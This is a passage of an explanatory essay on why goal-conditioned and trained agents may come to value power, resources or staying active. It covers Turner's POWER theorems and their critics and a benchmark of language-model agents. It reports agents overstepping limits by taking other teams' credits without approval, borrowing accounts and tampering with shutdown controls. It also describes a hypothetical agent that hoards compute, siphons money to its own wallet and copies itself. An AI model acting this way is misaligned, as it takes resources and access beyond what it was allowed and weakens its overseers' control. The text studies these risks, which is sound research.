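Here b(s) is the goal-agnostic component. If the network learns V exactly, the split is just another way of writing V. It matters when the network learns the average, b(s), well and the remainder badly. This failure is plausible because every training example at s helps determine b(s), whereas only examples with similar goals help determine the remainder.

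An error in the goal-agnostic component can also change behaviour, while an error that depends only on the goal can't. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses V(s, g) to choose between several policies, and notes that only the order of the estimates matters. An error shared by every option therefore has no effect, as in the key game, but adding 0.3 to one state's estimate for every goal can put that state first each time.

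### A hub and four leaves

Suppose four places, the leaves A to D, each connect only to a fifth place, the hub. The agent can move along a connection or stay where it is. The goal is equally likely to be any of the five places, and V(s, g) is 0.9 to the power of the smallest number of steps from place s to goal g.

| Agent's place | Goal: hub | Goal: A | Goal: B | Goal: C | Goal: D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
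| Hub | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Leaf A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.866 |

The hub has the higher average because it is at most one step from every goal. When the goal is a leaf, the hub is only a means, and it is useless to an agent already at that leaf.

Now assume, for illustration only, that a network learns the averages correctly but keeps only a fraction λ (lambda) of the goal-specific remainder. Real networks may not err in this uniform way. With A as the goal, the estimates are

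hub: 0.92 + λ(0.9 − 0.92) = 0.92 − 0.02λ

leaf A: 0.866 + λ(1 − 0.866) = 0.866 + 0.134λ

Whenever λ is below 0.054/0.154, or about 0.35, the network's estimate is higher for the hub than for the leaf that is already the goal.

Whether this keeps the agent from its goal depends on whether it can wait. At the hub, A has a higher estimate than the other leaves for any λ greater than 0, so an agent that has to move every turn still goes to A. An agent that can wait stays at the hub if λ is below 0.35. Adding leaves raises this threshold, to 0.42 with ten leaves, but at this discount factor it never reaches 0.48.

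Short embeddings can cause the same error without any assumption about λ. Suppose the network computes V as an inner product and each embedding is a single number. The least-squares fit to the full five-by-five table of values gives the hub 0.909 and leaf A 0.855 when the goal is A. All the embeddings have the same sign, so the network ranks the places in the same order for every goal. With two numbers per embedding, the best fit still rates the hub above at least one leaf when that leaf is the goal. Three numbers can be enough to avoid this.

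Something similar may happen in larger problems. In *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) analysed a related inner-product form for the values of a fixed policy. They found that it captures long-range structure in the environment but ignores small-scale structure, which would include the difference between a goal and the place next to it.

Unfamiliar goals are the worst case. The additive learner from the key game can be adapted to show this, with a feature for the state in place of the key and a feature for each combination of state and goal in place of the contexts. Once it has learned G goals exactly, the state's weight is G/(G + 1) times the state's average value over those goals. For a new goal, the combination feature has no learned weight, so the estimate is just the state's weight, which corresponds to λ = 0. A network that recognizes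 similarities between goals should do better.

### How the average relates to power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power using almost the same average. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives a reward R(s) in each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for R. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

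POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward for where it already is. The later rewards have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which is γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns their sum into an average per step. Without it, the measure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

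If the training goals follow the same distribution in every state and the network has learned the optimal values, then b(s) is the average of V*(s), and

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (b(s) − E[R(s)])

When every state has the same expected reward, the subtraction and the scaling don't change the order, so b and POWER rank the states identically. If the agent in the hub example collects a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, all values become ten times as large, and the expected reward is 0.2 in each place. The hub's POWER is then (9.2 − 0.2)/9 = 1, and a leaf's is (8.66 − 0.2)/9 = 0.94. The maximum here is 1, and the hub reaches it because the agent can get from there to any place in one step and stay.

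The two rankings can differ when some places are goals more often than others. Say A is the goal 60% of the time and each other place 10%. On the original scale, the average is 0.933 for A and 0.91 for the hub. POWER is 0.97 for A and still 1 for the hub. The average is higher for A because it includes the reward the agent often gets for already being there. POWER subtracts that reward.

In practice, the way training pairs goals with states may matter more. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that an agent's states are correlated with its goals, because it acts to reach them. Suppose a skilled agent always starts at the hub and its goal is always a leaf. It visits leaf A only when A is the goal, so the average value at A is 1, compared with 0.9 at the hub. The goal-agnostic component of a network trained on this experience favours the leaves, whereas POWER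 favours the hub. Picking a new goal at every step, independently of the state, would remove the correlation, but the agent would then move almost at random. The preference for hubs therefore depends on training with a good mix of goals at each state, for example by relabelling stored steps with randomly chosen goals.

The values a network learns also depend on how its agent actually behaves, which may be far from optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five possible end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. If the reward of each end state is random between 0 and 1, an optimal agent can expect 0.83 per step in the long run. An agent that knows how to reach only three end states can expect 0.75, and one that acts at random can expect 0.5. The state that leads to the hidden options has more POWER, but another state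 may be more useful to an agent that hasn't found them.

For an agent that doesn't adapt to its goal, a hub is no more valuable on average than any other state. Blier and colleagues note that for a fixed policy, the value of a state for a goal place is the discounted time the agent will spend at that place. This adds up to 1/(1 − γ) over all places, whatever the starting state, because the agent has to be somewhere at each step. So a state can be more valuable on average only to an agent that can use it differently for different goals.

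Some training methods distort the average further. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes one that learns from recorded steps and gives more weight to those that turn out better than the current estimate. This approximates the value of the best recorded action, but one common version doesn't separate the effect of a good action from good luck. Suppose a state leads to a place worth 1 with probability 0.1 and to a worthless place otherwise, and the method gives outcomes above its estimate nine times the weight of those below it. Ignoring the discount, the estimate settles at 0.5 instead of 0.1. The paper reports that the method still performs well in practice. However, it would overestimate the value of states with risky options for every goal those options could reach by luck.

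### Why optimal policies tend to seek power

Turner and colleagues' main theorem is about optimal policies, and a small example shows the idea. An agent chooses between a dead end, A, and a corridor that leads to B or C. It stays forever in whichever of A, B or C it reaches, and only its long-run average reward counts. Any three different rewards can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. The highest reward is at A in two of these and at B or C in the other four, so the corridor is the best choice in two-thirds of the assignments.

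The theorem extends this counting argument to environments where one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, made of different states in the same arrangement. For any reward function, at least half of the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states make the larger set at least as good as the smaller one. Shutdown is typically a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying active usually leaves many outcomes open, so policies that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They also tend to avoid dying at once in Pac-Man, even though most of the reward functions are nothing like the game's score.

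*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the guaranteed share for avoiding a dead end in one small environment from one half to three quarters. It also extends the result to several kinds of agent that don't act optimally.

Seeking POWER isn't always optimal, though. Turner and colleagues give an example with independent random rewards in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal for a third of reward functions, while the other leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for two-thirds. POWER depends on how much reward the agent can get on average, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how many reward functions make the action the best choice, so a state that is very good for a few goals can have high POWER and still be a worse choice for most.

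The theorem compares optimal agents that each have a single reward function, and an optimal agent at its goal leaf stays there, so the theorem doesn't predict that a network will overvalue the hub. That error arises when one network serves many goals and partly confuses them. Turner and colleagues connect the two ideas only in passing, remarking that the regularities Schaul and colleagues found across value functions suggest that some states are valuable for many rewards. Critics such as Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, doubt that the theorems settle the separate question of whether trained agents come to want power.

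### When the average is the right answer

A goal-agnostic component can be useful. If a robot has to wait somewhere before it learns its goal, the hub is the right place, because its expected value is 0.92 there and only 0.866 at a leaf. The average value across goals is also a sensible estimate when the network receives a goal it can't interpret, provided the goal is likely to resemble those in training. In that case, the agent can reasonably head for a central position.

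Valuing the hub regardless of the goal becomes a mistake when the network has learned to interpret the goal but gives it too little weight. An agent might wait at the hub because its goal is unclear, or it might wait there when a familiar goal is one step away. The behavior looks the same, but the second case is context-free wanting because the hub is of no further use.

Some designs rule out the error. If the same encoder is used for the state and the goal, and the value is the negative distance between the two codes, the value at the goal is 0 and no other state can have a higher value. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses a distance for some tasks but has separate encoders for states and goals, so it lacks that guarantee.

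### What trained networks show

A network that relies too much on the average should lead its agent to the same few places whatever the goal. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Dash trained small goal-conditioned networks on grids, mostly of 8 by 8 squares, with 20 random starts for each of five settings. After training, the agent always moved to the neighbouring square with the highest estimate for its goal. Dash recorded where the agent ended up for every combination of starting square and goal.

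In 54.1% of the 7,760 combinations of network and goal, the agent ended up in the same trap, a square or loop of squares away from the goal, from at least half of the starting squares and from more of them than led to the goal. In these cases, it reached the goal from 7.3% of starting squares. It reached the goal from at least three-quarters of starting squares in 17.4% of all combinations.

The hub error would produce traps like these, but they have other possible causes. Each network trained for only 500 episodes, so many may have learned badly. Episodes also end at the goal and never start there, so on Dash's description the network gets no training target for the goal square. The agent enters that square only if the network extrapolates a high value to it. Some failures may therefore be extrapolation errors like those in offline learning.

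Dash doesn't report whether the same network has the same traps for different goals, the comparison that would identify a cause that doesn't depend on the goal. The maps for one network show a different pattern for each of three goals. For one goal the agent succeeded from every start, for a nearby goal it got stuck in a loop from most starts, and for a third it got stuck in one of several traps depending on where it started. A single fixed preference can't explain all of this. During training on the open grid, agents reached interior goals 40% of the time and edge goals 31% of the time. This could reflect a pull towards the centre, but edge goals are also further away on average.

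Hong and colleagues tested unfamiliar goals by training a simulated robot arm on goals in one half of the space, or on nearby goals only, and then continuing training on the rest. In one version they froze f, the part that doesn't receive the goal, and let only φ adapt. This version did better than an ordinary undivided network, but it levelled off well below a version in which both parts could adapt. They conclude that the network had not fully separated what depends on the goal from what doesn't. So f may have become specialized to the training goals, though they also suggest other reasons, such as limited data. Their f is a list of numbers that gives a value only when combined with φ, and they didn't test whether the arm tended to move toward positions that had been useful for the old goals.

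Other results suggest that value networks can use the goal well when it is familiar. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the value estimate usually rose along the best path to the goal in simulated block-moving tasks, which would be unlikely if the goal-agnostic component dominated. Policies that used this value network's goal representation still failed often, even when given perfect intermediate goals.

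Hyeon and colleagues explain this with an agent that can step left or right on a line of whole numbers. A representation that keeps only the distance to the goal is enough to compute the value exactly, but not to choose which way to step. An agent can therefore miss its goal even when its value estimates are right, so failure alone is not evidence of an inflated hub.

None of these studies measures how much a network relies on its goal-agnostic component. A search found no direct measurement elsewhere, and no study that compares POWER with what a trained network has learned. Turner and colleagues published code that calculates POWER exactly for small deterministic environments, but the result describes the environment under optimal play rather than a trained network.

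A direct test would be quick on small grids, where exact values are easy to compute and Dash's 8-by-8 networks train in minutes on an ordinary processor. The experimenter would average each network's estimates over the training goals, subtract that average, and regress what is left on the same remainder computed from the exact values. The slope of this regression estimates λ. A slope near 1 for training goals and much lower for held-out ones would mean that the network falls back on the average when the goal is new.

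The experimenter could then train new networks with most of the goals in one corner, still choosing each goal independently of the state it is paired with. This moves the peak of the average towards that corner. If the goal-agnostic component causes the traps, they should move towards it too, even when the goal is elsewhere in the grid. There would be no particular reason to expect this shift in traps caused by poor training or by the missing target at the goal.

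## The agent that gathers resources "just in case": why general-purpose means may attract value

The theorems about POWER concern agents that already choose optimally, and don't cover how training would give an agent its preferences. In 2024 Alexander Turner, who led the work on those theorems, started from training instead and argued that an agent rewarded for gaining resources in many different tasks may come to want resources for their own sake. This is the key game on a larger scale, with money or computing power as the key and almost every task as a chest.

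Turner illustrated the argument with an invented agent whose behavior doesn't require a long-term goal. It tends to reserve more computing power than its experiments need, just in case, and it negotiates so aggressively for revenue that it damages business relationships. When it earns money online for its user, it moves a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner sees this as closer to a statistical bias than to a plot, because any single decision, apart from the Bitcoin, could be an honest mistake. In a more dangerous version, which doesn't require a long-term goal either, the agent copies itself to another cluster in case something happens to its original weights. It explains that this will help it serve the user.

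### Six premises and two predictions

The argument runs as follows.

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce the behaviours that get tasks done reliably, and those behaviours will generalize.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power, which in Turner's examples includes money and compute.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
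5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens will probably favour power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. Another version of the argument has only a "decent chance" in both the last premise and the conclusion. The weaker wording is easier to defend, because someone could accept the first five premises and still think the agent has learned to get resources only when a task calls for them.

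Turner supports the argument by comparing it with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and agreeing with people wins approval in many kinds of conversation. Turner hypothesizes that training reinforces agreement until the chatbot routinely echoes its user's beliefs. The comparison supports the argument only to the extent that this hypothesis is correct.

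Turner also made two predictions about AI systems built within three years, meaning by 2027. One is that people will find it easier to steer agents towards power than towards other goals. The other is that agents will seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan. He admits the predictions are imprecise, and he would take their failure as some evidence against his view.

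### Where the credit goes

Turner describes the mechanism only informally, but the additive learner from the key game can make it exact. The key's weight rose with the number of contexts in which the key was useful, and the same should hold for resources. Suppose an agent has resources and completes its task in each of N contexts, and the value is 1 each time. The learner represents context i with a "has resources" feature, which all the contexts share, and a feature that only context i has. Their weights, w and cᵢ, all start at 0.

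Each update in context i adds the same amount to w and to cᵢ, because both features are present. The shared weight is therefore always equal to the sum of the context weights. Once training has made every estimate correct, w + cᵢ = 1 in every context, so each cᵢ is 1 − w. The sum of N of these is w, which gives

w = N(1 − w), so w = N/(N + 1)

The same answer comes from looking for the smallest weights that fit the data, that is, from minimizing w² + N(1 − w)².

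| Contexts in training | Weight on "has resources" | Weight on each context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In a new context where resources are useless, an agent trained in nine contexts would still give up as much as 0.9 to get them.

The result assumes that the learner adds up its features, all features are equally strong, the weights start at 0, and resources were useful in every training context. Training contexts where resources were useless would lower the share, as they did for the key. Stronger context features would also lower it, in the same way that the lit key reduced the credit assigned to the tone in the pigeons. If the learner represents each context k times as strongly as it represents resources, the share becomes N/(N + k²), which is 0.5 instead of 0.9 for nine contexts and k = 3.

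Another assumption is that the agent always had resources. Suppose instead that in every context it sometimes runs out and then fails, for a value of 0. Within a context, situations with and without resources now differ only in the resource feature, and their values differ by 1, so the weight on resources has to be 1 even if there is only one context. If the learner also has a feature for each combination of resources and context, the weight on resources goes back to N/(N + 1), which is still most of the value if there is more than one context.

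This explains why an agent might value resources, but Turner's last premise also requires it to want them for itself. A second shared feature can model that. Suppose that throughout training the agent controls the money and the money belongs to its user, so the features "under my control" and "belongs to the user" always occur together. They get equal credit, N/(2N + 1) each, or 0.47 for nine contexts. Money in the agent's own wallet has only the first feature, and money in an account that only the user controls has only the second, so the agent values the two equally, although the user would not. A few training cases in which the money went to the wrong account and earned no reward would separate the features.

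Language models don't start from zero weights, because they are first trained to predict a huge amount of text. If that stage left a weight of −1 on "has resources", training in nine contexts would still raise it to (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. But this assumes the model adds up separate features, and a large network probably represents "resources I still need" as well. Language-model agents also usually choose actions with a policy instead of comparing value estimates, so for them the arithmetic at most describes how a habit might form.

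### Tokens and money

Animals and people learn to value objects that are useful only in exchange. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* defines a token as an object with no value of its own that gains value because the animal can trade it, usually for food. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, five monkeys learned to trade green chips, black plastic tubes and brass hooks. Each monkey could trade each kind of object for one particular food, and the pairings differed between monkeys. The experimenter held out a hand, said "give me", and gave the monkey the food once it had put a token in the hand.

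Money, by contrast, buys almost everything. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called it a generalized reinforcer, a reward that gets its power from many other rewards. In the calculation, a token that has bought one food in one setting has N = 1 and keeps half its value elsewhere, while money has a very large N and keeps nearly all of it. The calculation therefore predicts that people will keep collecting money where there is nothing to buy. They do, but this isn't good evidence for the mechanism, because people can spend the money later somewhere else, whereas a monkey can't spend a brass hook outside the experiment.

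An experimenter therefore has to separate liking the token from planning to spend it. *Economic Decision-Making in Parrots* describes a design that partly does this. A parrot hands back a low-value token, then chooses between the dry corn it buys and a token worth a better food, so the bird has to pass up food in front of it to get the better one. In a control condition, the experimenters replaced the high-value token with a medium-value one, in case the birds particularly liked the high-value token. But choosing a token was a good investment in all these conditions, because the birds could expect to trade it and were never offered a token that the experimenter no longer accepted.

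Tokens can also shape human behaviour that has little to do with buying things. *Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning* found that rewarding and punishing people's reactions to pain, with either tokens or social cues, could lower their sensitivity to it. The experimenters used tokens partly because they resemble money. The result confirms that tokens can act as rewards, but not that people keep wanting tokens that have lost their use.

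### Is a habit of saving just good sense?

One critic argued that Turner's story describes only ordinary instrumental behaviour. On this view, spare compute is like insurance or an extra check in new code. It is usually unnecessary but helps often enough to be worth having, and an agent that gave up whenever hardware failed or prices rose would be useless. The critic added that every agent has to stop working out reasons at some level. A muscle simply contracts when a nerve signals it, yet the movement still has a purpose. Likewise, the critic argued, if part of a network simply goes for resources and the whole agent benefits, it hardly matters whether we call that part's behaviour intrinsic.

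According to another commenter, Turner replied that the critic had the idea backwards. The parts are mechanisms that don't want anything themselves, but the agent they make up wants power, without any wider plan that calls for it. The critic could not follow this reply, which does leave the practical difference unclear.

Suppose spare compute costs 1, and without it a job fails 5% of the time, which loses 30. Buying it saves 1.5 on average, so it is worth the price even though it goes unused 19 times out of 20. Now suppose the user moves the job to a machine on which it can't fail, so the spare compute is worth nothing. An agent that bought it as insurance will stop, but one that has stored a value of 1.5 for spare compute will keep buying it until enough experience, or some reasoning about the new machine, corrects that value.

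The two sides expect different behaviour only once the resources are no longer useful and the agent can tell. The Bitcoin wallet is a separate case, because money that the agent hides from its user doesn't insure the user's task.

### What training can favour

If every job needs compute, an agent that gets it at every opportunity earns the same reward as one that gets it only when the job needs it, so, as in the shield game, training hardly favours one tendency over the other. Turner points out that the usual kinds of supervision share this weakness. A supervisor may check the outcome, such as whether the agent's code passes its tests, or the method, such as whether the code looks well written. Both agents can pass both checks. He would therefore like to base the training signal on the network's internal activity, where the two agents might differ.

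The two tendencies earn different rewards when the extra compute is wasted, but the difference may be small. If 95% of tasks need the compute and acquiring it lowers reward by 0.1, an agent that always acquires it wastes 0.1 in one task out of 20, or 0.005 per task on average. An agent that checks first avoids this loss, but if checking lowers reward by 0.01 through lost time or mistakes, the agent that never checks earns more. Training would then favour always acquiring compute, even in a network that could easily learn to tell when it is needed. If only half of the tasks need the compute, always acquiring it wastes 0.05 per task and checking is better.

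*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the stronger claim that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. It considers highly capable AI with broad goals that people did not intend. Such a system would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize anything else, and the high reward it earned would reinforce the goals that made it behave. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly.

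A system that hides its aims until deployment has to understand its supervisors and plan around them, while Turner's agent needs only a habit. A habit of reserving too much compute should appear during training, where developers can look for it and penalize it.

### Do the power theorems apply to trained agents?

Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones, which *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) attempted. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal in training, and that this goal is equivalent to a reward function under which the agent's training behaviour was optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition, and together they form the training-compatible goal set. In CoinRun, for example, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching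 the end of the level.

The trained agent then arrives in a state it never saw in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state it enters once, while carrying on leads to other new states, some of which it can visit repeatedly. Suppose the agent's goal makes shutting down the best choice. If we swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can revisit often enough, it collects the high reward more than once, and carrying on becomes better. The swap changes rewards only in states outside the training data, so the new goal is just as compatible with training as the old one.

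With n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine states, that is at least 90%. This fraction is a proportion of goals, whereas the similar formula for "has resources" measures how much value one feature receives.

A state is included in n only if its discounted number of visits is more than 1. If the agent needs 30 steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the count with γ = 0.9 is 0.9²⁹/0.1, or 0.47, so the state is left out. With γ = 0.99 the count is about 75, so it is included. An agent that cares more about distant rewards therefore has more ways to prefer staying on.

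Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal, which training picks at random from the set of goals compatible with training. There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The random choice is the hardest assumption to accept, because a network may learn some compatible goals much more easily than others. Turner objected to the idea of a learned reward function itself. He argued that reward changes a network's weights, which gives no reason to expect the network to contain a reward function and maximize it. He pointed to the actor and critic in CoinRun, which ended up with different preferences after the same training. Krakovna replied that the result concerns standard reinforcement learning and not language models.

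Even if all the assumptions hold, their agent avoids shutdown because staying on serves its learned goal in its current situation, which is not context-free wanting. An agent with Turner's habit might stay on even when it had nothing left to gain.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorems support the conclusions people draw from them. He separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals, that agents would therefore be likely to pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To get from the first claim to the last, we need to know what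 else the agent values and how strongly.

Thorstad's most striking objection concerns how the theorems count reward assignments. The agent described earlier chooses between a dead end, A, and a corridor to B or C, and the corridor is better for two-thirds of the ways to assign three rewards. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave. If A becomes four such rooms, there are six places where the highest reward can fall, and four of them are in Dreamland. Two-thirds of the assignments then favour Dreamland, even though the agent might do nothing useful there.

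If the theorems predict behaviour, designers could prevent harmful behaviour by adding harmless rooms to an agent's environment. But if a sensible agent would see that the rooms are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Defenders could answer that the count should reflect only differences that matter to the agent. The theorems would then need an account of what matters to trained agents, which they don't include.

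Thorstad also argues that we learn little about the agents we are likely to get by swapping an agent's rewards around. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her was never close to having the opposite preference, and adding more crimes to the options wouldn't make that preference more likely. Training, like upbringing, makes some preferences far more likely than others.

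This is a weaker objection to Turner's newer argument, which is about what training makes likely. Thorstad's reply to the key game is more relevant. He expects misgeneralization to become rarer as systems see a wider range of environments, and he reports that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, could explain why collecting keys without opening chests would be a mistake. The N/(N + 1) calculation gives a reason to doubt his expectation, because a wider range of contexts raises the value placed on resources if they are useful in all of them. A wider range helps when it includes cases where resources are useless. Explaining a mistake when asked, as GPT-4o did, is also different from avoiding it during a long task.

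*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Thorstad and the theorems. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim is of limited help in predicting what agents will do, because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than another. The claim should predict better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Turner's mild agent, which reserves a few spare processors, is about as far from that case as a power-seeking agent can be, so general arguments about power are little help in predicting its behavior, and we have to look at what agents do.

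### A test with ten language models

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether language-model agents take shortcuts that help them finish a job. The agents did seven tasks at a command line in a small simulated workplace with documents, logs, policies and tools. In one, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget is short. The official route is to scale the services down and request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. In others, the agent can submit a computing job under a higher-priority account that isn't its own, or tamper with the controls that will shut down its machine.

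The group ran ten models three times on each task in eight variants, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the workplace for the shortcut, and the group added two cases after reading the records, for a total of 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the number of these runs for each variant, out of 210. The group reports the totals for the baseline and the blocked variant, and the other counts are calculated from the overall total and the differences it reports.

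| Variant | Shortcut | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Somebody is watching | Forbidden but useful | 6 |
| Vague policy | Useful, rules unclear | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | Forbidden but useful | 3 |
| Permission | Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permission without a use | Permitted but useless | 1 |
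| Official route blocked | Forbidden, and the only way to finish | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted variants comes closest to testing for context-free wanting. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was useless, and obedience can't explain the difference because the rules allowed the shortcut in both variants. An agent with a large stored value for credits, accounts or continued running should have taken the shortcut even when it was useless. If we treat the runs as independent, one case in 210 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%.

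The result doesn't rule out a weaker preference for spare resources. Even with permission and a use, the agents took the shortcut in only 8% of runs, because the official route usually worked. A slight attraction to spare resources might never have outweighed the effort of getting them. The benchmark also records whether an agent crossed a particular boundary, so it could miss behavior like that of Turner's mild agent, which stays within its limits but reserves somewhat too much. Measuring how much compute agents request when they know exactly how much they need would be a better way to detect this preference.

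Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models together did so in 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three tasks, including the one with the borrowed credits, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. A general pull towards resources should appear in more models and tasks, so this pattern doesn't look like one, though the tasks also differ in how easy the shortcut is to take.

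Necessity had by far the largest effect. When the official route was blocked and 500 credits were still missing, GLM-5.1 took them from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked variant with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, and found shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models to report obstacles, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and providing an official way to record that the task was blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. Since simple instructions mostly stopped the shortcuts, either the agents wanted the credits only weakly or they never wanted them for their own sake.

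The evidence on Turner's two predictions is partial. The benchmark didn't compare how easily people can steer agents towards power and towards other goals. It did find agents taking resources and resisting shutdown without signs of a larger plan, as he predicted. But almost all of these actions were useful for the task at hand, so the critic's explanation, that this is ordinary instrumental behaviour, fits them at least as well. Three language models reviewed the records and judged by majority, with some further checking, that the agent had taken a shortcut to do its task in 83 of the 86 cases. Of those 83, the agent's text connected the shortcut to the task in 78, and the agent had tried the official route first in 74.

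Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the benchmark records only behaviour, not the goals behind it. They varied the workplace but not the models' training. A shortcut could come from a habit that reward had reinforced in other tasks, from patterns in the model's pretraining text, or from reasoning on the spot that the credits would finish the job. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to control what a model is rewarded for in training and then observe what it does in other situations.

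## Language-model agents: rewarded behaviour that carries over to other tasks

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested models that had already been trained. Other researchers have trained language models on one task and then tested them on others. Rewarded behaviour often carried over, sometimes to tasks very different from the training task. But language models choose their actions differently from the agents in the key game, which affects which behaviours can spread and what can correct them.

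### Training without a critic

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and its network gives a probability to each possible continuation, so the network is itself a policy. Developers usually train it with policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded answers more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares their rewards. Suppose five answers earn 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4, so training pushes the probability of the first two up in proportion to 0.6 and that of the other three down in proportion to 0.4.

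The group's average replaces the critic used to train the agent that hoarded keys, and even a model trained with a critic acts without it. So when a model repeats behaviour in a new task that earned reward in an old one, a tendency to act has carried over, but not necessarily a stored value. There is some reason to expect this to happen widely, since Lyle and colleagues found that policy networks generalized more between states than value networks did, at least early in training.

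Correction works differently too, because GRPO has no stored estimate that a missing reward could lower. It learns only from differences between answers in a group, so the stronger a useless habit is, the less often training has an answer without it for comparison. If a model picks up the key in 98% of its answers and now trains in rooms where the key only wastes time, all five answers in a group will include the key 0.98⁵, or 90%, of the time. When those five answers don't differ in any other way, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

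The same limit can protect a model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that a model trained on its own answers can only strengthen behaviour it already produces. If earlier safety training has made a harmful answer very unlikely, the model may never write it and so never be rewarded for it.

Language models may still contain something like a value estimate. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of neurons whose activity predicts the expected value of the model's current state, and another set whose activity predicts the TD error at each step of its reasoning. But the model may not use this activity to choose its actions. Researchers could look for a learned value of keys or credits by checking whether these neurons become more active when the model obtains something it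 has no use for.

Behaviour can also help to distinguish a habit from an attraction to a thing. Suppose a model often finished its jobs in training by using one particular command to take credits from a shared pool. It is then placed in a workplace where that command doesn't exist, no job needs credits, and there is another way to get them. A model drawn to credits would use the new route, while a model that learned only the command would have nothing to repeat. The test is less conclusive than for a maze agent, because a language model can learn an abstract habit, such as taking whatever is available, which is hard to tell apart from wanting credits.

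### Selfish play and other shortcuts

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. A player who meets the same partner repeatedly has to consider how the partner will react, but if the partner always cooperates, defecting earns 5 points a round instead of 3.

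In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its own payoff in the repeated game against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it three tests it had not trained on: the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result; Social Value Orientation, which measures how much weight somebody gives to another person's payoff when choosing between ways to split money; and a questionnaire about narcissistic admiration and rivalry. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the same model before training.

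Defecting had been the means to a high payoff, but the Dictator Game has no such move, so whatever carried over must have been more general than defecting. The model may have kept the training game's aim of earning as many points as possible, because nobody told it that the aim had changed. Keeping all the money would then be the best choice. Or the model may have become more selfish in general. The questionnaire results somewhat favour the second explanation, because the questionnaire has no payoff to maximize.

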